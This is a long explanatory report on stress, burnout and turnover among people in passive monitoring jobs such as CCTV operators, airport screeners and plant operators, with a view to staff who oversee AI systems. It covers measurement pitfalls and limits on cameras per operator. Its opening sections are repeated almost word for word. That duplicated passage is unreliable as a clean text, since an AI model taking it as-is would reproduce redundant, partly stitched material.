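# Stress, turnover and burnout in jobs that consist of watching: the field evidence and what it means for people who watch AI systems

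## What passive monitoring jobs are, and what strain, burnout and turnover mean

Passive monitoring is the work of watching a process that mostly runs without intervention, to notice and act on rare events. Most of the evidence about it comes from six occupations: CCTV operators, airport X-ray screeners, control-room operators in power stations and process plants, air traffic controllers on quiet nights, officers on ship bridges, and safety drivers, who sit in autonomous vehicles and take over when the vehicle makes a mistake. Organisations that run AI systems and agents now create similar jobs in human oversight, where a person is assigned to monitor, review or stop an automated system. Employers in the older occupations have had far longer to find out whether people in such jobs tire, lose interest or leave.

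### Two ordinary shifts

For *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. They observed for 592 hours, the equivalent of 74 eight-hour shifts. Two of the rooms ran eight-hour shifts and the third ran twelve-hour shifts. The smallest system had 16 cameras. The largest had over 100, but its main monitors generally showed only the 25 or so in the town centre. The pictures come without sound, and the operator cannot speak to anyone in them.

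Operators spend most of such a shift scanning. One afternoon, an operator saw four boys aged ten to twelve in a shopping precinct, decided that they meant to steal from a toy shop, and with a colleague kept two cameras on them for six minutes, but they came out with nothing. On another shift, an operator watched two hooded sixteen-year-olds cross a car park at night and muttered at the screen, willing them to try a car door, but they walked on. Norris and Armstrong counted 888 episodes in which an operator followed someone for more than a minute or took an outside request, such as one from the police. That is about one and a half an hour, or twelve in an eight-hour shift. This overstates the number of real events, because operators had no obvious reason for watching 36% of the people they followed. Boredom may explain some of this, although Norris and Armstrong attribute it to operators'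 attitudes to young, black and poor people.

CCTV operators often have other duties. Baillie (2019), in *Behind the Camera*, interviewed operators in a council control centre in northern England that had grown from 69 cameras in two towns to 128 in five. The centre also handles telecare alarms from elderly and disabled people. In a housing control room that the trade magazine Professional Security visited, operators could also let tenants without an entry fob into their block.

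A plant operator's quiet shift is different, mainly because the operator has company. In *An Observation Method for Analyzing Operators' Routine Activity in Computerized Control Rooms*, Izso and Antalovits (1997) describe a study, begun in November 1990, of nine shifts of a five-post crew at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary. Nothing went wrong on any of the shifts. For every five minutes, at least two observers scored how intense each person's activity was and whether it went mainly to the control task. Among the four operators who were there most, about 7% of activity went to the control task, about 80% went to other things, and the rest was mixed. These are shares of an intensity score, not of time worked. The other activities were conversation, listening to the radio, having coffee, eating, walking up and down and teasing colleagues. They were more common in the afternoon and at night,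 when fewer managers, repairers and visitors came through, and some operators told the researchers that without them they would fall asleep on a night shift.

Izso and Antalovits interpret this as compensation, with operators creating their own stimulation when the plant provides too little. Across the working hours of the two operators who attended all nine shifts, off-task activity fell as control work rose, with correlations of about −0.6 and −0.5. The labelling method partly explains these correlations, because each five-minute block got a single label and so could not count as both kinds of activity. Izso and Antalovits argue that the varying intensity scores and the "miscellaneous" label still left the two measures enough room to vary independently. I think the remark about falling asleep is better evidence than the correlations.

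## What passive monitoring jobs are, and what strain, burnout and turnover mean

Passive monitoring is the work of watching a process that mostly runs without the watcher, to notice and act on rare events. Most of the evidence about it comes from six occupations: CCTV operators, airport X-ray screeners, control-room operators in power stations and process plants, air traffic controllers on quiet nights, officers on ship bridges, and safety drivers, who sit in autonomous vehicles and take over when the vehicle makes a mistake. Organisations that run AI systems and agents now create similar jobs and call them human oversight, which means a person is assigned to monitor, review or stop an automated system. Employers in the older occupations have had far longer to find out whether people in these jobs tire, lose interest or leave.

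### Two ordinary shifts

For *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours between May 1995 and April 1996. Two of the rooms ran eight-hour shifts and the third ran twelve-hour shifts. The smallest system had 16 cameras. The largest had over 100, though its main monitors generally showed only the 25 or so in the town centre. The pictures come without sound, and operators cannot speak to the people in them.

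Operators spend most of such a shift scanning. Norris and Armstrong counted 888 episodes in which an operator followed someone for more than a minute or took a request from outside, such as from the police. That is about one and a half an hour, or twelve in an eight-hour shift. In one episode, an operator decided that four boys aged ten to twelve in a shopping precinct meant to steal from a toy shop, and with a colleague kept two cameras on the case for six minutes, but the boys came out with nothing. In another, an operator muttered at the screen, willing two hooded sixteen-year-olds in a car park to try a car, but they walked on. Twelve a shift overstates the number of real events, because operators had no obvious reason for watching 36% of the people they followed. Some of that watching may have come from boredom, although Norris and Armstrong attributed it to operators' attitudes to the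 young, the black and the poor.

CCTV operators often have other duties. For *Behind the Camera*, Baillie (2019) interviewed operators in a council control centre in northern England that had grown from 69 cameras in two towns to 128 in five. The centre also handles telecare alarms from elderly and disabled people. In a housing control room that the trade magazine *Professional Security* described, operators could also let in tenants who were without their entry fobs.

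Plant operators have more company on a quiet shift. *An Observation Method for Analyzing Operators' Routine Activity in Computerized Control Rooms* (Izso and Antalovits, 1997) covers nine shifts of a five-post crew at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, observed from November 1990. Nothing went seriously wrong on any of them. For every five minutes, at least two observers scored how intense each person's activity was and whether it went mainly to the control task. Among the four operators who were there most, about 7% of activity went to the control task and about 80% to other things, with the rest mixed. These are shares of the intensity score, not of time. The other activities were conversation, listening to the radio, having coffee, eating, walking up and down and teasing colleagues. There was more of this in the afternoon and at night, when fewer managers, repairers and visitors came through,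 and some operators told the researchers that without it they would fall asleep on a night shift.

Izso and Antalovits interpret this as compensation, meaning that operators create their own stimulation when the plant gives them too little. For the two operators who attended all nine shifts, off-task activity fell as control work rose, with correlations of about −0.6 and −0.5. Part of this relationship comes from the coding method, because each five-minute block got only one label, so more blocks of one kind left fewer for the others. Izso and Antalovits argue that the varying intensity scores and the "miscellaneous" label still give the two measures enough room to vary independently. The operators' remark about falling asleep is better evidence of compensation than the correlations are.

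The same kind of room can also be very busy. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, followed a crew through a planned reactor shutdown. The foreman went to his operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

### How passive the watching is

"Passive" describes how little the process needs from the watcher, but it is a poor description of the watcher's mental work. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth reports a field study at two Canadian nuclear plants, where operators kept finding ways during normal running to remove meaningless changes from their displays and make the important readings stand out. She concludes that this is closer to problem-solving than to waiting for a signal. The published account, *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), attributes the difficulty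 to picking relevant findings out of a noisy background rather than spotting a faint abnormality against a still one. In *Surveying the Scene*, Luff and Heath (1999) likewise found that staff in London Underground control rooms actively monitor what is happening.

This is compatible with the 7% at Paks. Izso and Antalovits coded visible behaviour and concede that their method does not capture what operators were thinking, so an operator who chatted while partly watching the panel would have been scored as off-task. An employer who judges operators' attention from video of the control room will make the same mistake.

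### Where the six occupations differ

These jobs differ in how often something happens, how fast the watcher must act when it does, and how much other work fills the shift. How fast the watcher must act matters most for safety. In a staffing method published by Britain's workplace-safety regulator (HSE, 2001), assessors compare the longest time a plant operator spends away from the control room with the shortest time in which a situation can become unrecoverable. If the absence is longer, and nothing reliable alerts the operator meanwhile, the staffing arrangement fails the assessment.

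The entries below are rough placings, and sites within one occupation vary a good deal.

| Occupation | How often something happens | How fast the watcher must act | Other work in the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV operator | An episode every 40 minutes or so in the 1990s rooms | Minutes; others usually intervene | Some, such as telecare alarms and door entry |
| X-ray screener | Bags arrive constantly; real threats are very rare | Seconds, before the bag leaves the belt | Bag searches and passenger checks |
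| Plant operator | Long quiet stretches, then bursts | Often minutes, depending on the process | Logs, tests, handovers |
| Air traffic controller at night | A few aircraft, with gaps | Seconds to minutes | Little |
| Ship's officer on watch | Rarely in open sea, often near coasts | Usually minutes | Position checks, log, paperwork |
| Safety driver | More rarely as the vehicle improves | Seconds or less | Almost none |

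The safety driver has the worst combination of rare events, no warning and nothing else to do. The screener differs from the others because the belt does not run unless someone is looking at it. Screening counts as passive monitoring only because the items the screener looks for almost never appear. Jobs watching AI can fall anywhere on these scales. Approving each of an agent's actions before it runs is similar to the screener's job. Watching a log with a stop button is similar to the safety driver's job if harm follows within seconds, and closer to the plant operator's if it takes an hour.

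### The vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the drop in detection, or the slowing of response, the longer someone watches. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they stayed on watch, though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test, a simulated display on which subjects watched a moving pointer for an occasional double step. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement*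 (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The cause is still unsettled. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from noise, become more reluctant to report one, or at times stop looking.

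These figures do not apply directly to a control room. The classic curves in the 2025 review come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, twenty times the rate at which the British CCTV operators found someone to follow. Rarer signals make detection worse in the laboratory, which suggests that detection in real jobs could be worse than the curves show. But a real shift also includes telephone calls, colleagues and other chores, and similar interruptions restored performance in Mackworth's subjects. Only field evidence from each job can show which effect is larger. The decrement is also a measure of performance, and a watcher can miss signals and still be well at the end of a shift.

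### Strain, burnout, disengagement and turnover

Strain is the harm a job does to the worker, short-term or lasting, such as fatigue, distress or poor sleep. Burnout is a narrower term. *Emotional Exhaustion and Job Satisfaction in Airport Security Officers* (Baeriswyl, Krause and Schwaninger, 2016), a survey of 1,127 screeners at one European airport, describes it as a syndrome with three parts: emotional exhaustion, or feeling drained; cynicism, a cold distance from clients, colleagues and the organisation; and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Most researchers treat exhaustion as the core, and many measure only that. The scale used in this survey is called "personal burnout" but covers only exhaustion, so it is worth checking which questions a burnout figure is based on.

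Disengagement means withdrawing attention or effort while still holding the job. Turnover is the number of workers who leave in a year as a percentage of average headcount; US agencies call it attrition.

Strain, burnout and turnover can easily occur separately and need not be stages of one decline. A plant operator who finishes a run of nights exhausted and recovers over four days off has strain without burnout. A burnt-out screener with a mortgage and long seniority may stay until retirement and never appear in the turnover figures. A CCTV operator who sleeps well and likes the job may still have stopped looking at half the screens. A well-rested safety driver may quit in the third month because a delivery firm pays more. A low quitting rate is therefore weak evidence that a job is bearable, and when many people quit, their reasons may have nothing to do with the watching.

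Disengagement is the hardest to recognise from outside. Izso and Antalovits think it is safer to allow operators some off-task activity than to make them sit through eventless hours doing nothing. *Life through a Lens*, a study of CCTV operators, describes informal rituals that operators perform alongside their official work of watching and reporting, and that soften the bad effects of what they see. A manager who bans all such activity as slacking may leave operators less fit to respond.

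### The job demands-resources model

Much of the research on these jobs uses the job demands-resources model to connect working conditions with their effects. The model sorts every feature of a job into demands and resources. Demands are features that require sustained physical or mental effort, such as workload. Resources are features that help the worker reach goals, ease the demands or allow learning, such as a supportive supervisor or freedom to decide how to work. In the model, high demands wear people down and lead to exhaustion and ill health, while resources produce motivation and commitment.

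The screeners fitted the pattern, in that workload predicted their exhaustion and supervisor support predicted their job satisfaction. Conflict between work and family life accounted for part of both links. Baeriswyl and colleagues expected supervisors to matter more than usual in this job, because strict procedures leave screeners little discretion and changing teams make it hard to rely on colleagues. The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether, for example, the workload or the exhaustion came first.

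The model fits quiet posts less well. Baeriswyl and colleagues measured workload with one statement about constant time pressure, which suits a busy checkpoint. An operator at a quiet post at four in the morning would disagree with that statement but might still be worn out from staying awake. This is underload, having too little to do to hold one's attention. The model can include it as a demand because staying alert through empty hours takes sustained effort, but a questionnaire about time pressure will miss it. At Paks, neither the operators' own fatigue ratings nor strain measured by a visual flicker test rose with the amount of control work. The two operators present throughout tended to rate a shift as harder when they had less self-chosen off-task activity, and the engineer on duty's ratings of difficulty did not track theirs. Nine shifts and two people are weak evidence, but they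 give a reason not to substitute a supervisor's impression for the watcher's. Researchers still dispute whether watching is stressful in itself or whether pay, status and schedules cause most of the harm.

### The choices in setting up a post

Official British guidance, CPNI's *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, deals with workload, vigilance tasks and shift patterns under separate headings, and an employer has to settle each of them separately too. For a monitoring post of any kind the decisions are these:

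1. What to measure, and from what date.
2. How many screens, feeds or systems to give one person.
3. What that person does in quiet hours, and who helps in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them.
4. How long a stint lasts, where the breaks fall and who works at night.
5. Whether anyone watches alone, like the sole watchkeeper on a ship's bridge.
6. Whether the post depends on someone taking over within seconds after hours of nothing.
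7. How much throughput to demand, and what supervisors are there to do.
8. What to pay, and how secure to make the job.
9. Which of these to change first when people struggle or leave, given that the task itself may not be the cause.
10. How far any of the answers hold when the thing on the screen is an AI system, and how many people the post then needs.

Measurement comes first on the list because it is the one decision that an employer cannot make late. If a survey starts after the first wave of workers has left, it will include only the people who could tolerate the job.

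## Measuring burnout and turnover in a monitoring workforce

Counting the people who leave is the simplest part of an audit, and an employer can start on the day the post opens. Measuring burnout requires a questionnaire, and the results are easier to misread than a count of departures.

### Counting the people who leave

Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by average headcount, so a control room that averages 40 staff and loses 10 has turnover of 25 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, which defines the terms behind the official US figures, sorts departures into quits, layoffs and discharges (including sackings), and other separations. Quits are voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers to other sites. Those count as other separations, as do deaths and departures due to disability.

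Quits come closest to showing whether people want the job, but an auditor should record every type of departure, because the work could also cause departures that don't count as quits. For example, an employer might sack an operator for sleeping on shift, or an operator might leave with a heart condition after ten years of night shifts.

Some of the official rules suit a national survey better than a monitoring post. The Bureau leaves out moves within one location, so a watcher who transfers to another job in the same building does not count as a leaver. It also counts contractors under the firm that employs them, so an organisation that hires its watchers through an agency could lose all of them and still record no turnover on its own payroll. The auditor should get the agency's records and count every departure from the watching post, wherever the person went.

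Published benchmarks can also mislead because an "annual average" rate may be a monthly one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* (June 2026) defines this rate as the year's separations divided by the sum of twelve monthly employment levels. An employer with 40 percent annual turnover would therefore appear as 3.3 percent, and anyone comparing the rate with a yearly figure must multiply it by 12. An older edition divided by average employment instead, which gives a yearly rate.

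### Annualising a short period

The annual turnover rate implied by a few weeks of data is the number of leavers divided by the headcount, multiplied by 365 over the number of days. Officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, had to work without pay during a government shutdown that began on 14 February 2026. In the first 24 days the agency lost 305 employees, according to CBS News' *TSA absences double during shutdown, 300 officers quit*. That is 0.61 percent of about 50,000 officers, or about 9 percent a year. Kelley (2026), in testimony for the officers' union, put attrition at 17.1 percent in 2022 and 8.6 percent in 2024, so people were leaving during the shutdown at roughly the 2024 rate.

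The time of year can also affect comparisons of turnover. Nguyen McNeill (2026) told Congress on the TSA's behalf that about 1,110 officers left in October and November 2025, around the time of an earlier shutdown, over 25 percent more than in the same months of 2024. Annualised, those departures give a rate of about 13 percent, which would suggest a rise of more than half from the 8.6 percent for 2024. The comparison with the same two months is fairer, because leaving may be seasonal and the two sources may define attrition differently.

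According to AAAE's *Hearing Report*, a summary by an association of airport executives, Nguyen McNeill told lawmakers in April 2026 that officer attrition was nearing 25 percent. The published counts give a much lower yearly rate. Someone may have mistaken a 25 percent increase for a 25 percent rate, but nobody can check this without the number of leavers, the headcount and the period.

Small teams should not annualise a single month's turnover. If 20 watchers have a normal turnover of 30 percent a year, one leaves every two months on average. By chance alone, two or more will leave in about one month in eleven, and that month annualises to at least 120 percent. A rolling twelve-month count is much steadier.

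### Recruits who leave within six months

The yearly turnover rate does not show whether new or experienced staff are leaving. To find out, the auditor takes everyone hired in a given period, waits until six months after the last one was hired, and divides the number who left within six months of being hired by the total number hired.

Sources often use different denominators for turnover rates. Government Executive's *One in Five TSA Screeners Quits Within Six Months* (2019) reported an inspector general's finding that about a fifth of the 9,600 screeners hired in fiscal 2017 left within six months. The TSA's own figure was 16 percent. Federal News Network reported the audit's finding as a quarter of the 8,000 officers who left. Both fractions come to about 2,000 people, but only the share of recruits measures how likely a newcomer is to stay, because the share of leavers also falls when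 more long-serving staff leave. The Federal News Network broadcast also put overall attrition at 17 percent, with nearly 11 percent for full-time officers and nearly 27 percent for part-timers, so it helps to count the two groups separately as well.

Retention looks better than it is when the count includes people who were hired too recently to have had much time to leave. *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that one US airport in the late 1990s still had 142 of the 993 screeners trained over about a year, or 14 percent. Some of the 142 had presumably finished training only weeks before, so a new screener's chance of lasting a full year was even lower.

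An employer who cannot wait six months to measure retention can estimate it by calculating, for each month of service, what share of the people who began that month left during it. If 5 percent leave in each month, about 74 percent (0.95^6) will still be in post after six months.

### What 126 percent a year can mean

GAO reported average turnover of 126 percent among screeners at 19 large US airports in 1998–99. At that rate, a workforce with 100 posts that are always full provides 100 person-years of work a year, while 126 people leave and are replaced. If the workforce is in a steady state, the average completed stay is 100/126 of a year, or about 9.5 months.

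A room with 100 posts can lose 126 people a year even if most of its staff stay for years. Suppose that 70 of the posts never change hands and the other 30 turn over 4.2 times a year. Then 30 × 4.2 = 126 people leave each year, after less than three months on average. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the total that most people stay for nine or ten months.

Employers can distinguish these workforces by the share of recruits who leave within six months. If everyone has the same constant chance of leaving, 126 percent turnover means that about 47 percent of recruits leave in that time. If all the departures are from 30 posts, about 88 percent do. An employer whose departures are spread evenly should look for a cause that affects people at every stage, such as pay or the roster. If the departures are concentrated in a few posts, the employer should look first at recruitment, training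 and the first few weeks.

The same arithmetic can be used to check a study that GAO also cites, in which about 90 percent of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience. With 100 steady posts and 126 hires a year, at most 63 of the screeners can have joined in the last six months. For 90 of them to be that new, annual turnover would have to be at least 180 percent. Six of the 19 airports were above that level, but the average was below it.

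Averages across sites can also mislead. Turnover at the airports ranged from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St Louis. The simple mean is 148 percent, so the 126 percent average is probably weighted by the number of screeners. An organisation with several control rooms should report turnover for each one separately.

Even a correct turnover figure depends on what other work is available. Newsmax's *TSA Staffing Crisis Threatens Passenger Air Travel* (2026) quotes a union leader in Boise who believed that many more officers would have left in a stronger job market, and that more people who did not want to be there were staying. Turnover figures don't count people who stay reluctantly, so an employer has to ask staff to learn about them.

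### Choosing a burnout questionnaire

The main candidates for measuring burnout are the Maslach, Oldenburg and Copenhagen inventories. The table below compares them using the National Academy of Medicine's *Valid and Reliable Survey Instruments to Measure Burnout* and, for the Maslach version, its publisher's page (Maslach, Jackson and colleagues, *MBI*). The last column is a judgement about jobs that consist of watching.

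| Questionnaire | What it covers | Length and cost | What it misses in a job without clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslach, General Survey | Exhaustion, cynicism about the work, confidence in one's effectiveness | 16 questions; paid licence | Boredom; the effectiveness questions are hard to answer when nothing happens |
| Oldenburg | Exhaustion (physical, mental and emotional) and disengagement from the work | 16 questions; free | Boredom; any sense of accomplishment |
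| Copenhagen | Fatigue in general, from work and from clients | 19 questions, or 13 without the client part; free | Boredom; cynicism and disengagement |

The Maslach inventory comes in several versions, and choosing the wrong one can make the results useless. The original is for people who work with clients, and one of its statements is about having become more callous toward people since taking the job, which someone who watches a reactor cannot sensibly answer. *The Hungarian adaptation of the work-related Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* explains that cynicism in the General Survey refers to the work itself. The National Academy of Medicine lists the medical version at $15 for an individual report and $200 for a group report.

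For a new monitoring post, the Oldenburg inventory is probably the best choice. It is free, and according to *Transcultural Adaptation of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI) for Brazil and Portugal*, the inventory's developers meant its two dimensions to apply outside the human services. Unlike the Copenhagen inventory, it covers disengagement. But its disengagement questions are about negative attitudes to the work, so they can miss an operator who likes the job but has stopped watching.

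Employers should use the same questionnaire throughout an audit, because a change of questionnaire could look like a change in the workforce. The disengagement scale of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory correlated at 0.6 with the closest scale of the Maslach Burnout Inventory among 232 Greek employees, but at only 0.37 among 528 South African construction workers.

Using only the exhaustion questions saves time but misses a distinction that matters in quiet jobs. Maslach and colleagues call workers "overextended" if they are high only on exhaustion and "disengaged" if they are high only on cynicism. Disengaged workers' experience of their workplace is closer to that of workers with full burnout. An overextended operator may need a lighter workload, but this may do nothing for a disengaged operator, whose cynicism Maslach and colleagues link to poor relations at work and missing resources. In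 a job that already has too little to do, a lighter workload could make things worse for the disengaged operator.

Cynicism is also harder to measure than exhaustion. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* cites a review of 98 studies in which Maslach scores had an average reliability of 0.87 for exhaustion and 0.71 for cynicism, where 1 means no measurement error. At those levels, an individual's cynicism score is uncertain by about half a standard deviation and their exhaustion score by about a third.

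Claims that some percentage of staff "are burnt out" deserve suspicion whichever questionnaire they come from. The old Maslach threshold for high exhaustion marked off the top third of a reference population, and the 2016 manual dropped it because it had no diagnostic validity. The Copenhagen thresholds have no better support. An audit should report the average score and the spread of scores on each scale.

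A single question is enough for a frequent check on exhaustion. In the version the National Academy of Medicine describes, workers choose among five statements, from enjoying the work with no symptoms to feeling completely burned out. Among 308 rural clinicians, the answers correlated at 0.72 with the full Maslach exhaustion scale but at only 0.41 with the scale for callousness toward patients. Asking the question monthly might therefore reveal that a team is becoming exhausted, but probably not that its members have stopped caring. None of these figures comes from people whose job is to watch screens.

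### Who is missing from the answers

Survivor bias, the error that comes from surveying only workers who have not yet left, can be large. Suppose 100 recruits fill in an exhaustion questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Forty find the job hard and score 4.0, while the other 60 cope and score 2.5, so the mean is 3.1. If 30 of the 40 leave before the employer runs a survey, 10 people at 4.0 and 60 at 2.5 remain, and the mean falls to 2.71. No individual's score has changed, but a manager who changed the lighting in the meantime may conclude that it reduced exhaustion.

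The bias can also be upward. If other employers hire away 30 of the people who cope, the mean rises to 3.36.

The way to account for staff who leave is to survey everyone in the first week, at three, six and twelve months, and when they leave, then compare each person's scores with their own earlier ones. An employer who started too late can still estimate a range for the full group's mean by assuming high and low scores for the leavers. If the 70 people who remain average 2.71 and 30 have left, the full group's mean would have been 3.1 if the leavers had all scored 4.0, and 2.65 if they had all scored 2.5.

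Non-response has a similar effect among people who are still employed. Baeriswyl and colleagues surveyed European airport screeners and got usable forms from 61 percent of the staff they approached. They compared respondents with company records and found slightly too few young screeners and too few with two years' service or less, the groups in which an employer would look for early leavers. They also posted forms to screeners on long absences. Other employers should do the same, because forms handed out at a briefing don't reach staff who are off sick.

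Team leaders handed out most of the forms in that survey. This may not have affected the answers, but workers in safety-critical jobs have reasons to be careful about what they report. An air traffic controller or plant operator who admits to exhaustion may fear losing a medical certificate, a licence or a place on the roster. If such fears lead workers to under-report exhaustion, they do so most in jobs where admitting it carries the greatest risk, and licensed controllers could appear healthier than CCTV operators who risk nothing by answering honestly.

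An outside body should therefore collect the survey answers, hold the codes that link each person's forms over time, and give managers results only for groups of perhaps ten or more. A promise of anonymity isn't believable in a team of six, so interviews by an outsider will probably reveal more than a questionnaire.

### When cause and effect come from the same form

Most studies of these jobs measure working conditions and exhaustion with the same questionnaire, filled out by the workers themselves. Someone in a bad mood may rate both as worse, which creates a correlation even if the conditions do no harm. Researchers call this common-method variance. If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer, mood alone produces a correlation of 0.2 between them.

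Two related studies of US primary care doctors suggest that the link between burnout and quality of care can depend on how quality is measured. The National Academy of Medicine reports that burnout, measured with a single question, was associated with errors and poor care that the doctors reported themselves. When researchers instead reviewed the charts of 1,419 patients, they found no relationship between burnout and the quality of care. Charts can miss errors that doctors remember, so the review does not prove that burnout is harmless. The different results are still a reason to take at least one of the measures in any comparison from a source other than the questionnaire.

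Reverse causation is a separate problem, because exhaustion may lead an operator to experience an ordinary number of alarms as too many and complain about workload. An auditor can guard against this by taking workload from the alarm log and checking whether more alarms in January predict higher exhaustion in March among operators who had the same exhaustion scores at the start of January. Even this would not prove that workload causes exhaustion, since pay or staffing may have changed over the same weeks.

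### What records add

Records of absence, overtime and errors cover people who do not answer surveys. Absence may also change sooner than turnover. CBS News reported that in the opening weeks of the 2026 shutdown, unscheduled absence among TSA officers rose from about 2 percent to an average of 6 percent, while officers left at roughly the 2024 rate. Weather caused some of the rise, since 77 percent of officers at New York's Kennedy airport were absent on the day of a blizzard. Much of the rest probably came from missed pay, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the strain of watching X-ray images.

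Overtime shows how departures affect the staff who remain. Government Executive reported that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that staff shortages had lowered morale and led to further departures. A monitoring room that covers vacancies with extra shifts may therefore have higher turnover the next year, even if the work stays the same. Comparing each person's hours with the planned roster is more useful than averaging overtime across the room, because an average can hide the fact that two people are taking all the extra night shifts.

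Error logs are the weakest of these records in a quiet job, where there are few real events to miss. They also change when reporting practice changes. Recorded explosive devices at US checkpoints rose from 353 in 1996 to 2,764 in 1997, and GAO called the 1997 figure particularly unreliable because it included canisters of mace and pepper spray. Planted tests, such as a false alarm or a hidden test object, are better. But rare signals are harder to detect than common ones, so results from ten tests a shift will overestimate how well watchers would catch a real event that comes once a year.

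### A minimum set of measures

Each of these measures needs a comparison group. The most useful is usually other staff at the same employer who work similar shifts for similar pay but do not spend their time watching.

| Measure | When to take it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Quits and all departures, split by contract | Monthly, as a rolling twelve-month rate | Similar shift jobs at the same employer over the same twelve months |
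| Share of recruits gone within six months | For each intake, once all could have served six months | Recruits to those jobs in the same quarter |
| Exhaustion and disengagement (Oldenburg), with a question on boredom | First week; three, six and twelve months; exit | The same person's first score, and staff in those jobs |
| Unscheduled absence | Monthly | The same months last year, and other staff at the site |
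| Hours worked per person | Monthly | The planned roster |
| Planted tests caught, and time taken | Spread over all shifts | The same watchers early and late in a stint, by day and by night |

A small team's average exhaustion score has a wide margin of error. If scores vary as much as they did among the European screeners, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average for twelve watchers is uncertain by about half a point either way, which is more than the fall from 3.1 to 2.71 in the survivor example. A team of that size learns more from following each person over time and recording why each leaver went than from comparing its average with anyone else's.

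## How many screens one CCTV operator can watch, and what the work does to operators

Once an employer knows what to measure, they must decide how much one person should watch. In CCTV rooms, the workload often grows without anyone planning it, because adding a camera is easier than adding an operator. University of Hull (2020) cites estimates of about 4.2 million cameras in Britain by the mid-2000s and up to 6 million in public places by 2013, although nobody has a reliable count.

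### Crowded control rooms

For *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), Keval and Sasse observed work in 13 CCTV control rooms and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers. They found too many cameras and too few operators, along with badly configured equipment, poor recordings, systems that did not work together and poor communication between the people involved. Earlier researchers had identified the same failures, and Keval and Sasse saw no improvement in control-room design over the previous decade. Adding operators would do little about badly positioned cameras, and with so many faults in the same rooms, it is hard to tell how much the shortage of operators contributed.

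Some control rooms in the literature have far more camera views per operator than any guideline allows. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a review of about 40 publications, describes a study by Dubbeld of a room with 1,100 camera views for three operators, or two at night. The operators looked at each view briefly and switched often. When they spotted an incident, they called the police and immediately turned to other cameras, because those views would otherwise have gone unwatched for too long. As a result, nobody followed the incident while the police were on their way.

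Schreibers and colleagues also report what Gill and colleagues found when they observed British control rooms for the Home Office. Operators with more than about 100 views mostly responded to calls instead of searching for incidents. The review says the chance of detecting an incident is "substantially reduced" above 100 cameras per operator, but gives no figure for the drop. An employer should not treat 100 as a safe limit everywhere, because CCTV systems and their settings vary a great deal, as the foreword to the evaluation by Gill and Spriggs (2005) stresses.

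### Where the limit of 16 comes from

Most guidance sets a maximum of 16 pictures for one operator to watch at once. The ergonomists Wood and Clarke, whose advice Schreibers and colleagues summarise, allow 16 if the pictures show little movement and nine if they show a lot. When an operator must find targets reliably, Wood and Clarke recommend one active monitor, with the others blank until an alarm or event turns them on. The American Public Transportation Association sets a limit of ten screens, or fewer when the pictures are busy.

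Several of these numbers may come from one experiment, and if so, their agreement is not independent evidence. Hegedűs and Tóth (2024), in *Key Factors of Efficient Operator Activities*, connect the limits of 16 and nine with a study that Tickner and Poulton published in 1972. In that study, people supervising 16 monitors noticed more when there was less activity on each one. They were more likely to miss an incident if it was short or took up a small part of the picture, and telephone calls disrupted their watching.

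In their review, Schreibers and colleagues found useful field experiments by only one group, Wood and his colleagues, and considered these too few to generalise from. In one experiment, ten traffic operators looking for objects on the hard shoulder of a road were more reliable but somewhat slower when they checked one picture at a time than when they saw four together. Many reports of other experiments omit the screen size or viewing distance. Every document in the review concerned analogue systems.

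Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, which followed from the same Dutch research project, points out that real control rooms use far more than 12 to 16 images per operator and that their users are satisfied. Their satisfaction shows that operators find the job tolerable, but it is weak evidence that they detect much, because they seldom learn about the incidents they missed.

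Pikaar proposes counting "scenes" instead of screens. A scene is a set of related images, with any other relevant data, that the operator watches for a single purpose. Several views of one town square might make up one scene, while the same number of views of unrelated buildings would make several. Counting scenes describes the mental work better than counting screens, but the employer still needs to know how often the operator looks at each picture.

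### How often a glance meets an event

Suppose an operator has 60 cameras. The system shows 12 at a time for 10 seconds and then moves to the next group, so all 60 appear once every 50 seconds. Suppose also that the operator's eyes sweep perfectly, spending an equal 0.83 seconds on each picture. If an event is equally likely to start at any moment, and is shorter than the gap between glances, the chance that a glance meets it is:

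(length of event + length of glance) ÷ time between the starts of successive glances

For a 30-second event, this is 30.83/50, or about 62 percent. For a 5-second event, such as a snatched bag, it is 5.83/50, or about 12 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of cameras at the same pace. The last row shows the daytime load in Dubbeld's control room.

| Cameras for one operator | Time for a full sweep | Chance of meeting a 30-second event | Chance of meeting a 5-second event |
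|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5 seconds | 100% | 78% |
| 16 | 13 seconds | 100% | 44% |
| 60 | 50 seconds | 62% | 12% |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 37% | 7% |
| 367 | About 5 minutes | 10% | 2% |

There is no sudden fall at 100 cameras. If detection does collapse at about that point in real control rooms, it is probably because a full sweep has become so slow that operators stop trying to complete one, a change in behaviour that Gill and colleagues observed.

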